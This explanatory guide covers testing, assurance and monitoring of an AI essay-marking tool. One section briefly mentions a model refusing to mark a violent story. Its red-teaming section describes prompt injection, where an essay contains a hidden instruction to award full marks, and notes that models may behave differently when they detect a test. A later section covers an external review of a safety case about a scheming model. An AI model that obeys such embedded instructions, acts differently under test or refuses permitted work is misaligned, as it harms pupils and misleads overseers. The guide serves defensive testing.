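Under TS 42119-2, the testers rank the risks and choose a treatment for each. For example, the board's risk register lists missing last pages, so they test the scanner. Some risks need a treatment other than a test, such as the fallback plan for a breakdown in results week. Treating one risk can also increase another. If the company sharpens its scans so that the model misreads fewer words, the sharpening may erase some pupils' faint pencil corrections.

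The specification arranges tests by level, from the smallest parts of a system to the whole. For AI, it adds two levels, data quality testing and model testing, which usually come between unit testing and integration.

| Test level | Example for the essay tool | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit testing | The page counter gives the right total for 50 prepared files | Whether the parts work together |
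| Data quality testing | Examiners re-mark a sample of the training essays | Whether the model learned the right things from good data |
| Model testing | The model marks essays that people have transcribed perfectly | Whether misread handwriting spoils the marks |
| Integration testing | Testers feed in scripts with missing, rotated and repeated pages | Whether the finished tool marks accurately |
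| System testing | Handwritten essays go through the whole tool, from paper to proposed mark | What examiners will do with the marks |
| Acceptance testing | Examiners use the tool in a supervised trial | Rare failures, and anything that changes afterwards |

Suppose the model makes serious errors on 1.2 per cent of perfectly transcribed essays, and misread handwriting causes serious errors on another 1 per cent. The model meets the 2 per cent limit when tested alone, but the whole tool exceeds it, with serious errors on 2.2 per cent of essays.

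The company should fix the criteria for passing before anyone sees a result. If the plan allows 12 serious errors and the tool makes 13, somebody will suggest leaving out one of the 13 essays because it has a coffee stain. That may sound reasonable, but nobody will be looking for stains on the essays that the tool marked well. The plan should settle which essays count, how the testers will choose them, what happens when the tool returns no mark, and how many versions of the tool may take the test. The AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 9*, allows providers of high-risk systems to test at any point in development but requires them to do so before the system goes on the market or into use.

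### Methods that complement testing

Testing covers only the cases that someone runs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), a draft companion to TS 42119-2, describes formal methods, simulation and evaluation as ways to learn more about a system than those cases show.

Formal methods prove mathematically that a system has a property. Fair marking is too hard to specify for such a proof, but an engineer might be able to prove that the software follows the fallback rule and never releases a failing mark without an independent mark from an examiner. The draft covers simulation mainly for machines that act in physical surroundings, such as self-driving cars, so simulation has little use here. Evaluation includes checking calibration, which means comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. If the tool reports 95 per cent confidence in each of a batch of marks,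 about 95 per cent of them should be right. The board needs to check calibration before using low confidence to decide which essays an examiner should read.

It is too early to write Part 3 into a contract as a finished standard. The first final draft went back to committee in October 2025 after a vote. ISO/IEC registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026, and that was still the most recent version on sale in August.

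### How many essays are enough

The company tests the whole tool on 1,000 essays, drawn at random from those its developers have never seen, and counts 12 serious errors. The observed rate is 1.2 per cent, but a tool with a higher true rate could have produced the same count by luck. The company needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be. A one-sided 95 per cent upper bound gives an answer. If *n* is the number of essays and *k* the number of serious errors, the bound is the value of *U* that solves

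Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *U*ⁱ × (1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* essays from *n*. The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer serious errors if the true rate is *U*. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*) gives *U*.

For 12 errors in 1,000 essays, the bound is about 1.9 per cent, just inside the 2 per cent limit. A 13th error would raise it to about 2.1 per cent, so 12 is the maximum for passing this test.

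The requirement applies to each group as well as to the total. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 essays are by pupils who are still learning English, and 3 of those have serious errors. The bound for this group is about 7.6 per cent, so the company has not shown that the tool is safe for them. But a tool with a true rate of exactly 2 per cent would make serious errors in 3 or more of 100 essays about a third of the time, so the company needs a bigger sample from this group to tell whether the tool is safe for them.

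The smallest sample that can support the claim is one with no errors. With *k* = 0 the formula becomes (1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05, and the company needs an *n* for which 0.98ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The value is 0.0503 at 148 essays and 0.0493 at 149, so the company needs at least 149 error-free essays. The minimum rises to 236 essays with one serious error, 313 with two and 386 with three.

A sample of exactly 149 essays would be too small, because a good tool would usually fail the test. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 per cent, half the limit, the tool would make at least one in 149 essays more than three-quarters of the time. With 1,000 essays and 12 errors allowed, the same tool would pass about 79 per cent of the time. The company therefore needs about 1,000 essays from pupils learning English, even though they are only a tenth of the candidates, because the required sample size depends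 on the error rate and hardly at all on the size of the group.

If the company collects extra essays from one group, it has to weight each group's error rate by that group's actual share of essays when it works out the overall rate. Suppose pupils learning English write 10 per cent of essays, and there are serious errors on 3 per cent of their essays and 1 per cent of the others. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2 per cent, however many essays from each group the company tested.

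Some groups will be too small to support the 2 per cent claim. If the board can find only 60 essays by pupils who dictate their answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.9 per cent even if the system marks all 60 correctly. It makes sense to keep an examiner marking these pupils' essays.

All of these figures depend on assumptions that a hurried team can easily break. The bound is valid only for a single test. If a tool whose true rate is at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one of five equally poor versions will pass. Each new version needs fresh essays, and the plan should limit the number of attempts. The formula also assumes that the essays are drawn independently. A thousand essays from ten schools contain less information than a thousand from five hundred schools, because pupils with the same teacher tend to write in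 similar ways, so the tool's errors on their essays tend to occur together.

### Repeated runs and small changes

The 2 per cent limit applies to one mark for each essay. But a large language model can give different answers to the same input, or to inputs that differ only trivially. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on easy questions. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and ran each question six times on 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent.

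Part of the fall occurs because small error rates add up over sixteen tries. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of failing each time would get through all sixteen only 72 per cent of the time. The best models did better than that because they kept failing the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four tries on 97.9 per cent of questions and right all four times on 97.5 per cent, so when it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong again. For Google's much smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two figures were 83.6 and 52.6 per cent, so its answers often changed from one try to the next.

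This difference affects which safeguard will work. If the essay tool's mistakes vary from run to run, the company can mark every essay twice and send the ones with different marks to an examiner. If the tool makes the same mistakes every time, a second run will only repeat them.

Testing near-copies of a question can reveal failures that a single version misses. When the twelve best models were tested on groups of four near-identical questions, most groups with any failure had failures on just one question. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. A developer who corrects an essay-marking tool's mark on one essay therefore learns little about how it will mark similar essays.

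An acceptance test for the essay tool could start with 100 essays and make four versions of each that deserve the same mark. Testers could scan the essay on another machine, have someone copy it out in different handwriting, or change the names of people and places. They would run each version through the tool four times. The board might require all sixteen marks to be within 3 points of the examiners' mark for at least 95 of the 100 essays. The 2 per cent limit would still apply, because most pupils get one mark, so the single-run error rate determines how many of them the tool harms. Consistency matters most to pupils who appeal, and to pupils who wrote equally good essays and expect the same result.

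*Humanity's First Exam* also contains some practical lessons for test planners:

- **Test the settings that will go on sale.** GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the sixteen-try measure fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent when Kelly and colleagues turned its reasoning effort down. A company that tests the expensive setting and sells the cheap one has not tested its product.
- **Decide what a missing answer means.** Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.4 percentage points. The essay tool might refuse to mark a story that contains violence. The board should count that as a failure, or else count the examiner's time as a cost.
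- **Test handwriting especially hard.** Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the models' weakest categories although people found it easy. More reasoning helped much less with vision than with mathematics.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also gave the models no tools and asked for single answers, while a real marking system would have software around the model that could catch some mistakes or add others. BSI's draft standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026) is more general and covers statistical methods for checking whether a model withstands changes in its inputs.

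### Trying to make the tool fail

A random sample of old essays will contain few attempts to deceive a machine, because no machine marked them. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people look for ways to make a system fail. The company could recruit a teacher who coaches pupils for this examination, a security specialist and some recent candidates. They might insert an instruction to award full marks in the middle of an essay, surround an empty argument with phrases from the marking scheme, or submit a memorised essay on a different question. The attempts should look like ordinary essays, partly because some general-purpose models behave differently when they detect a test.

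A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one is much weaker evidence that there are none, because the attackers may have missed something. Their attempts also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they are not a random sample. The plan should still set a release criterion. For example, the company might refuse release if anyone finds a trick that a 16-year-old could memorise and that reliably adds more than 3 points.

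After fixing a weakness, the company should have the attackers try new versions of the same trick, then repeat the accuracy test on fresh essays. A filter that rejects any essay containing the words "full marks" would stop one attack but also reject an honest essay about examinations.

There is still little guidance on testing and validating AI systems before release. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is to cover red teaming, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is to cover quality assessment of systems that generate text from prompts, but neither has been published. More guidance exists on security. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before release, expects the operator to test again before deployment, and encourages the use of independent testers.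 The advice to use independent testers is sound, although HackerOne has a reason to stress it because it sells independent security testing.

### Separating builders from testers

Developers make poor final testers of their own work, even when they are honest. An engineer who built the tool assuming that pupils write on the lines will probably make the same assumption when choosing test essays. The test lead should therefore pick the essays and run the final test. The board can also keep a set of essays that the company never receives and run the tool on them itself. Outsiders know less about where a system is weak, so the developers should give them a list of suspected faults.

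The answer key also needs protection. TS 42119-2 uses the usual term "ground truth" for the labels that testers compare a model's outputs with, but ISO/IEC notes in the definition that these labels do not always match reality. The examiners who agree the marks for the test essays should not see the tool's marks, because they may move their own marks closer to the tool's and make it look better than it is.

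Checking the grading afterwards can introduce a subtler bias if only the failures are reviewed. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers, tested Google's models alongside competitors' and used a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3 per cent of them as possibly right. Using a competitor's model was a good precaution, but this review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Similarly, if two examiners find serious errors in 12 of 1,000 essays and a third re-reads only those 12, the number of essays with serious errors can fall but never rise. The third examiner should also re-read a random sample of the other 988, without knowing which essays were marked as having serious errors.

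### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. A company might advertise that its model agrees closely with human markers on a public collection of essays. Such a score can help the company choose which models to try, but the board's pupils, questions, marking scheme and scanner are different. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A board therefore can't assume that another institution's result will hold for its own pupils, or that its own result will still hold if the prompt is rewritten.

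The model's training data may also have included the questions. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private because developers can train on published ones, deliberately or by accident.

A statistic can also make a system look more accurate than it is. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI agent's marks with a human grader's on twenty handwritten university exam papers. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but the agent's marks were 0.68 higher on average, even though it had detailed marking criteria. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, and it is unaffected by a constant difference between them. If the essay tool gave every essay exactly 4 points too many, its marks would correlate perfectly with the correct ones despite all being seriously wrong.

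Twenty papers and one human grader are too few to establish how generous AI marking is in general, and the human may have marked harshly. But *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* cites several other studies in which AI marked more generously than people, by about 3 percentage points in one. For each group of pupils, the board should ask for the average difference between AI and human marks on essays like its own, and the number of large differences in each direction.

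### The supervised trial

The last step is to try the tool in a real examination. Article 9 of the AI Act permits testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 5338, however, validation depends on evidence from the system's real setting, and stakeholders have to ratify the validation. A provider could therefore comply with Article 9's testing rules and still have nothing to show the board about how examiners use the tool.

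A trial can also produce misleading evidence, particularly when examiners see the tool's mark and then confirm or correct it, because their corrections include only the errors they notice. Suppose the tool marks 5,000 essays and makes serious errors on 150 of them, or 3 per cent. If the examiners notice and correct 50, the error rate calculated from their corrections is 1 per cent, which is within the limit, but 100 pupils still have badly wrong marks. The more the examiners defer to the tool, the lower the measured error rate, and it would be zero if they accepted every mark.

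To measure the tool, the board needs marks from examiners who have not seen its output. To measure the examiners, it needs to know what they would have done alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, separates two effects. It counts automation bias when a person's unaided estimate was right, the AI was wrong, and the person's answer with the AI was also wrong. Anchoring is a shift from the unaided estimate towards the AI's, which the researchers measure as

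|*assisted* − *unaided*| ÷ (|*assisted* − *AI*| + |*assisted* − *unaided*|)

If an examiner would give an essay 16 without the tool, the tool proposes 7, and the examiner settles on 10, the result is 6 ÷ (3 + 6), or 0.67, which means the examiner moved two-thirds of the way to the tool's mark. A value of 0 means the tool had no influence, and 1 means the examiner adopted its mark. The board should record both measures, because an examiner who changes a 7 to a 10 is logged as overruling the tool, even though the pupil still loses 6 points.

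The board can also use the deliberately wrong marks it gives a separate group of examiners to help interpret the log. If those examiners correct 35 of 100 planted errors, the 50 corrections in the main trial suggest about 143 serious errors (50 ÷ 0.35). This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but it is far closer to the truth than 50.

The planted errors should come late in the trial and close to the deadline. On the first morning, examiners who know the board is watching will probably read every essay carefully. After 300 essays, an examiner using a tool with a 1.2 per cent error rate will have seen only about four serious errors and may no longer expect any.

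For pupils, the most important comparison is between examiners who use the tool and examiners who don't. The board can randomly assign essays to be marked with or without the tool, then have two other examiners agree a mark for each essay without seeing the earlier marks. About 1,000 essays in each group would usually be enough to detect an increase in serious errors in released marks from 1 per cent of essays without the tool to 3 per cent with it. If the board finds such an increase, it should refuse the tool, even if the tool passed every earlier test.

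## Records, safety cases and outside review

Most people who rely on the essay tool won't have seen its tests or trial, so they have to judge it from documents. Records contain facts such as who wrote the training essays and how many marks were wrong. A safety case is an argument, based on those facts, that the tool is safe enough for a stated use. The company writes most of these documents about its own product, so the board has to decide how much to trust them and whom to ask for a second opinion.

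### What each record is for

| Record | When to write it | Main readers | What it should tell them about the essay tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for a dataset | While collecting the data | Developers and auditors | Which schools the essays came from, who marked them and which pupils are missing |
| Model card | When the model is ready for others to use | Developers who build on the model | What the model is for, how it scored in tests and where it does badly |
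| System card | Before the whole product goes on sale | Buyers, researchers and the public | How the model, scanner and examiner's screen work together, and what went wrong in testing |
| Test report | Straight after each test | Whoever approves the release | Which version the testers ran, on which essays, and the result |
| Log | Automatically, during use | The company, the board and anyone investigating a complaint | Which version proposed a mark and what the examiner did with it |
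| Technical documentation | Before release, with updates after each change | National authorities | Whether the tool complies with the AI Act |

Timing matters most for the datasheet. If the company writes it two years after collecting the essays, the employee who knew why one region sent none may have left.

Datasheets and model cards began as voluntary proposals. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested datasheets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, later built them into its platform. The AI Act has since made some of this documentation a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

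### The file that Annex IV requires

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the nine parts of the technical documentation. They include a description of the system, the risk management, the changes made during its life and the plan for monitoring it after release. Some of the details would be demanding for the essay company:

- Datasheets must cover where the training data came from and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them.
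- The people responsible must date and sign every test report.
- The file must give the tool's accuracy for specific groups of people as well as its overall accuracy.
- The company must explain why its metrics suit this system.

A complete file would therefore include both the overall rate of serious errors and the much less certain result for pupils learning English.

Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, an authority must be able to judge from this file whether the system complies. But education systems are self-assessed, so nobody outside the company has to read the essay tool's file before release. Under the procedure set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and documentation. For some biometric systems, a notified body (an outside organisation approved to assess products)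 examines both, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* describes.

An authority may not open the essay tool's file until years later, after a complaint. To prepare, the company can ask someone outside the project to use the file to answer a question an investigator might ask, such as which version marked a particular essay and how accurate that version was for pupils like the one who wrote it.

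### How complete the records are in practice

Most of the evidence comes from model cards on Hugging Face, because anyone can read them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. It found a card for 99.6 per cent of the models and safety-specific fields for 75.2 per cent. The safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures behind them. Developers can't do much with such a warning, because it doesn't include how often the model fails or under what conditions.

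Less popular models are worse documented. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that over 31 per cent of the available models had no card in March 2025. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher on documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Chae and colleagues, who compared popular models only with each other, found almost no relationship between downloads and the depth of documentation. A model with many downloads is therefore likely to have a card, but its download count is a poor guide to how thorough that card is.

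Model cards most often leave out the information a safety reviewer would look for first. In a check of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65 per cent covered safety evaluation and about 60 per cent covered bias, often superficially.

These studies matter to a company that builds its tool on a downloaded model. The company should treat the model card as a starting point and run its own tests for anything the card leaves vague. The studies don't cover the confidential files that companies write under Annex IV, which may be better than model cards because the law prescribes their contents.

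### Records that engineering systems generate

Software can produce many of these records as a by-product of the work, including details that people rarely track reliably by hand. Alenezi describes registries that store each version of a model with its test results, and lineage systems that link a prediction to the code, data and processing run that produced it. If a pupil appeals in September, such a system could identify the version that marked the essay in June, even if the company has replaced it twice since.

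An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licences and documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one automatically for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The required fields, such as the serial number and format version, were complete in every record, but the fields drawn from model cards were on average only 19.5 per cent complete. About 39 per cent of the records named a dataset. Nearly all had a model description, but only 211 descriptions had meaningful content instead of placeholder text.

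The generator probably accounts for some of the gaps. Almost every record had the same two of five metadata fields filled and the other three empty. Nearly 98,000 models are unlikely to share the same omissions unless the software had no way to fill those fields. The study is therefore better evidence of what automatic records contain than of what developers wrote. For a buyer, this means a record can pass an automatic check for required fields and still contain almost nothing about safety.

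Some systems also sign records during training so that readers can detect later tampering. A signature can't establish that the original contents were right. If careless examiners marked the training essays, for example, the signed record will correctly identify the dataset but won't show that the marks are unreliable.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system's logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI share a decision. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, when someone exercises oversight and who is responsible for the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline,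 so it hasn't shown that the extra records prevent harm.

If the essay tool's log shows that an examiner confirmed a mark nine seconds after opening a four-page essay, that is good evidence that the examiner didn't read it. A gap of ten minutes is much weaker evidence that the examiner did read it, because they might have been doing something else. Software also can't work out why the company chose a 2 per cent limit or decided to leave a group out, so someone has to write those reasons down when making the decision.

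### What a safety case contains

A folder of complete records can still leave a reader unsure whether the tool is safe enough, because nobody has explained how the facts lead to that conclusion. A safety case supplies the explanation. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the parts of one in a method called Assurance 2.0:

- A **claim** states a property of the system. The top claim is the conclusion, and smaller claims support it.
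- **Evidence** consists of documents that establish facts, such as a test report.
- An **argument** is the rule that connects the evidence or the smaller claims to the claim above.
- A side claim gives further justification for an argument or states an **assumption** behind it.
- **Counter-evidence** takes the form of "defeaters", which are doubts or objections that challenge any of the other parts.

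*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the reasoning. These need different remedies. For example, new evidence can replace a bad test report, but it won't fix flawed reasoning.

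### A short safety case for the essay tool

The company might write this case after testing the tool on 1,000 essays. The case covers only the marks the tool proposes, so the board would need a second branch about what examiners do with them.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In next summer's examination, the tool will make serious errors on fewer than 2 per cent of essays in every group of pupils whose essays it marks |
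| Argument | If the tool meets the limit for each group on the test essays, and next summer's essays are similar, it will meet the limit next summer |
| Claim A | It meets the limit for pupils who are fluent in English |
| Evidence for A | 9 serious errors in 900 essays, so the true rate is plausibly no higher than about 1.7 per cent |
| Claim B | It meets the limit for pupils learning English |
| Evidence for B | 3 serious errors in 100 essays |
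| Claim C | Next summer's essays will be similar to the test essays |
| Evidence for C | The test essays are a random sample from last summer's examination |
| Assumptions | The marking scheme stays the same, the examiners' agreed marks are correct, and examiners mark the essays of pupils who dictate |
| Counter-evidence | With only 100 essays, the true rate for pupils learning English could plausibly be as high as 7.6 per cent |

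The counter-evidence is an undercutting defeater. The test report may be perfectly accurate, but its sample is too small to support claim B.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects and every claim above it unsupported. Claim B is therefore unsupported, and so is the top claim. Claim A keeps its support, but the top claim covers every group, so good results for 90 per cent of the pupils can't make up for missing evidence about the rest.

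The company has three options. It can test about 1,000 essays by pupils learning English, which would remove the defeater if no more than 12 had serious marking errors. It can narrow the top claim by leaving these pupils' essays to examiners. Or the board's chief executive can accept the doubt as a remaining risk, but an error rate of 7.6 per cent would mean 760 badly wrong marks among these 10,000 pupils, which is far too many to accept when a larger test could resolve the doubt.

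A safety case also needs an expiry condition. If the board changes its marking scheme in April, one of the case's assumptions fails and the case no longer supports using the tool in June, even though the model has not changed.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, because a team that has to show its tool is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The company's staff could easily have written a top claim about all pupils together and supported it with the overall result of 12 serious errors in 1,000 essays, which is within the limit. Every statement in the safety case would be true, but a reader would not learn how often the tool made serious errors on essays by pupils learning English.

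The best-known example is the Nimrod military aircraft that Britain lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, as calling the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. His report also described a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*. But Haddon-Cave advised making safety cases about managing risk instead of assuming safety, so the Nimrod is stronger evidence against bad safety cases than against safety cases in general.

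Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, is the most prominent critic of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, for the suggestion that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored. They reject some common objections, such as the belief that teams only write a safety case at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. That concession is somewhat more persuasive because Hawkins also led the AMLAS guidance, in which every stage contributes to a safety case. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

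One remedy, which *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for, is to search systematically for objections, known as defeaters, and record how the team answered each one. The team can also build a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. Someone arguing that the essay tool is unsafe, for example, would probably soon find the small sample of English learners. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting each defeater, because teams describe them inconsistently and reviewers struggle to follow them. In two case studies, the forms exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in the reasoning.

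These methods still depend on people who want to find problems. A team under pressure can list twenty weak objections, answer them all and leave out the strong one. The other remedy is to have outsiders review the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on such a review of a safety case meant to show that one of Google DeepMind's models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that such harm would take exceptional stealth. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Six people spent about four person-months on the review, so a small company could do only a much shorter version.

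### A test of third-party assurance

Outsiders can also examine how an organisation built its system. In June 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Assessors interview people in six roles, from leaders to the communities the system affects. They also collect data, code and documents, and then fill in a maturity matrix.

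The matrix divides each stage of the lifecycle, from the first proposal to monitoring, into narrower topics. For each topic, assessors rate the process and the outcome separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. The board's process would be lagging if nobody had considered how examiners mark essays now, and its outcome would be lagging if the present arrangement was better than the tool in every relevant respect. The separate ratings are useful because a team can do careful work and still get a poor result, or get a good one by luck. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, and the lowest means the assessors did not have enough access to judge it.

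The researchers tried the method on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn, and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked for their views.

The interviews revealed that the firm had built its tagging tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost knowledge as staff changed, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. The researchers conclude that an organisation that can have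 only one assessment should probably have it early.

Most of the experts thought the method was comprehensive and easy to learn, although one found it too general. Some non-technical staff struggled with the questions, and a housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. One expert, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked for agreeing to third-party assurance.

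This evidence is encouraging but early. The researchers ran both trials themselves and had no comparison group. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the trials tested the matrix's ratings of process much better than its ratings of outcomes. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market for AI assurance.

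### Choosing a reviewer

The Carnegie Mellon researchers call a reviewer "third-party" if they are outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. That definition would include a consultant the company pays, so a buyer told that a third party has checked a product should ask who chose the reviewer and who paid.

| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, such as the company's auditor | Potentially everything, including abandoned versions | Knows the product well but may share its builders' assumptions | Depends on the company for a salary |
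| Contracted, such as a consultancy | Whatever the contract allows | Has probably seen other companies' systems but must learn this one | Wants the client to come back |
| Fully independent, such as a university team | Published material, unless the law or the company provides more | Varies widely | Gains nothing from a favourable result but may gain attention from a critical one |

The DeepMind review shows how limited access constrains outside reviewers. The reviewers had no model of the system under review and no details of which teams would use it, and they had to choose their own definition of severe harm. They could still find flaws in the reasoning because the argument was public, but they could not check whether unpublished work had already dealt with some of those flaws. An internal auditor could have checked this quickly, but might never have questioned the premise about stealth.

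Law can improve both access and incentives, as when a city requires employers to commission bias audits of their hiring tools. In the EU, *Article 43* of the original AI Act lets the European Commission replace self-assessment with assessment by a notified body for AI systems used in education. The Commission would have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Until the Commission does this, the board has to get outside review through its contract with the company.

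In a sensible arrangement, the board would choose and pay the reviewer, and the company would open its records. The reviewer could spend the first days trying to refute the safety case and the rest checking the weakest evidence, including by rerunning the tool on essays the company has never seen. Payment should not depend on the result, and the reviewer should have the right to publish a summary. Without that right, the board could commission three reviews and show schools only the favourable one.

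## Monitoring, changing and retiring a system in use

Suppose the board approves the essay tool after larger tests show a serious-error rate of 1.2 per cent. That figure applies to one version of the tool and one summer's essays, and pupils, questions and scanners all change. The board has to keep checking the rate, and if it no longer holds, somebody has to decide whether to repair the tool, return to an earlier version or switch it off.

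### The continuous validation procedure

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 5338 lists six activities for continuous validation. For the essay tool, they might look like this:

1. **Watch the inputs.** The company compares incoming essays with the training essays to detect data drift.
2. **Watch the performance.** Examiners mark fresh essays to detect concept drift, and the company looks for odd changes in the spread of marks.
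3. **Watch other requirements that may change.** These include fairness between groups and the time the tool takes to return a mark.
4. **Decide on maintenance.** A named person decides whether to retrain the model, repair something else or do nothing.
5. **Apply limits or a safe fallback.** The standard suggests boundaries on the output or a switch to a safer model. The board's fallback is an examiner.
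6. **Set the frequency of checks.** The board could check daily while marking is under way, and again after any change to the marking scheme or the scanner.

The results go into a validation log, which should also record decisions to do nothing. If a system keeps learning without human involvement, the standard calls for an automatic return to an earlier version when performance crosses a threshold that the organisation sets.

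Practice is less settled than this list suggests. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods. Some workshop participants did not know what their organisation would do once it detected an anomaly. The board should therefore write down in advance how it will respond to each alarm. Rao and colleagues also suggest that researchers have neglected the monitoring of how people and AI systems work together. For the board, this includes monitoring whether examiners still read the essays.

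### A shift in essay length

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of data drift. It compares the share of cases in each band before and after:

PSI = Σ (*new share* − *old share*) × ln(*new share* ÷ *old share*)

| Essay length | Training essays | This summer | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | −0.10 × ln(0.833) = 0.018 |
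| Long | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |

The total is about 0.12, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the short essays. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means significant change. But the cut-offs vary, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as significant.

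Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of cases and bands. A proper test multiplies PSI by *nm* ÷ (*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of old essays and *m* the number of new ones. If nothing has changed, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With three bands, it would then exceed 5.99 only about 5 per cent of the time.

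Suppose there are 50,000 training essays. If the new shares come from only 40 essays, the result is about 4.7, so the shift could be luck. If they come from 1,000 essays, the result is about 114, and luck is not a plausible explanation. With 100,000 new essays, even a move of one percentage point from medium to short would give about 22. So the test can show that a shift is real even when it is too small to matter.

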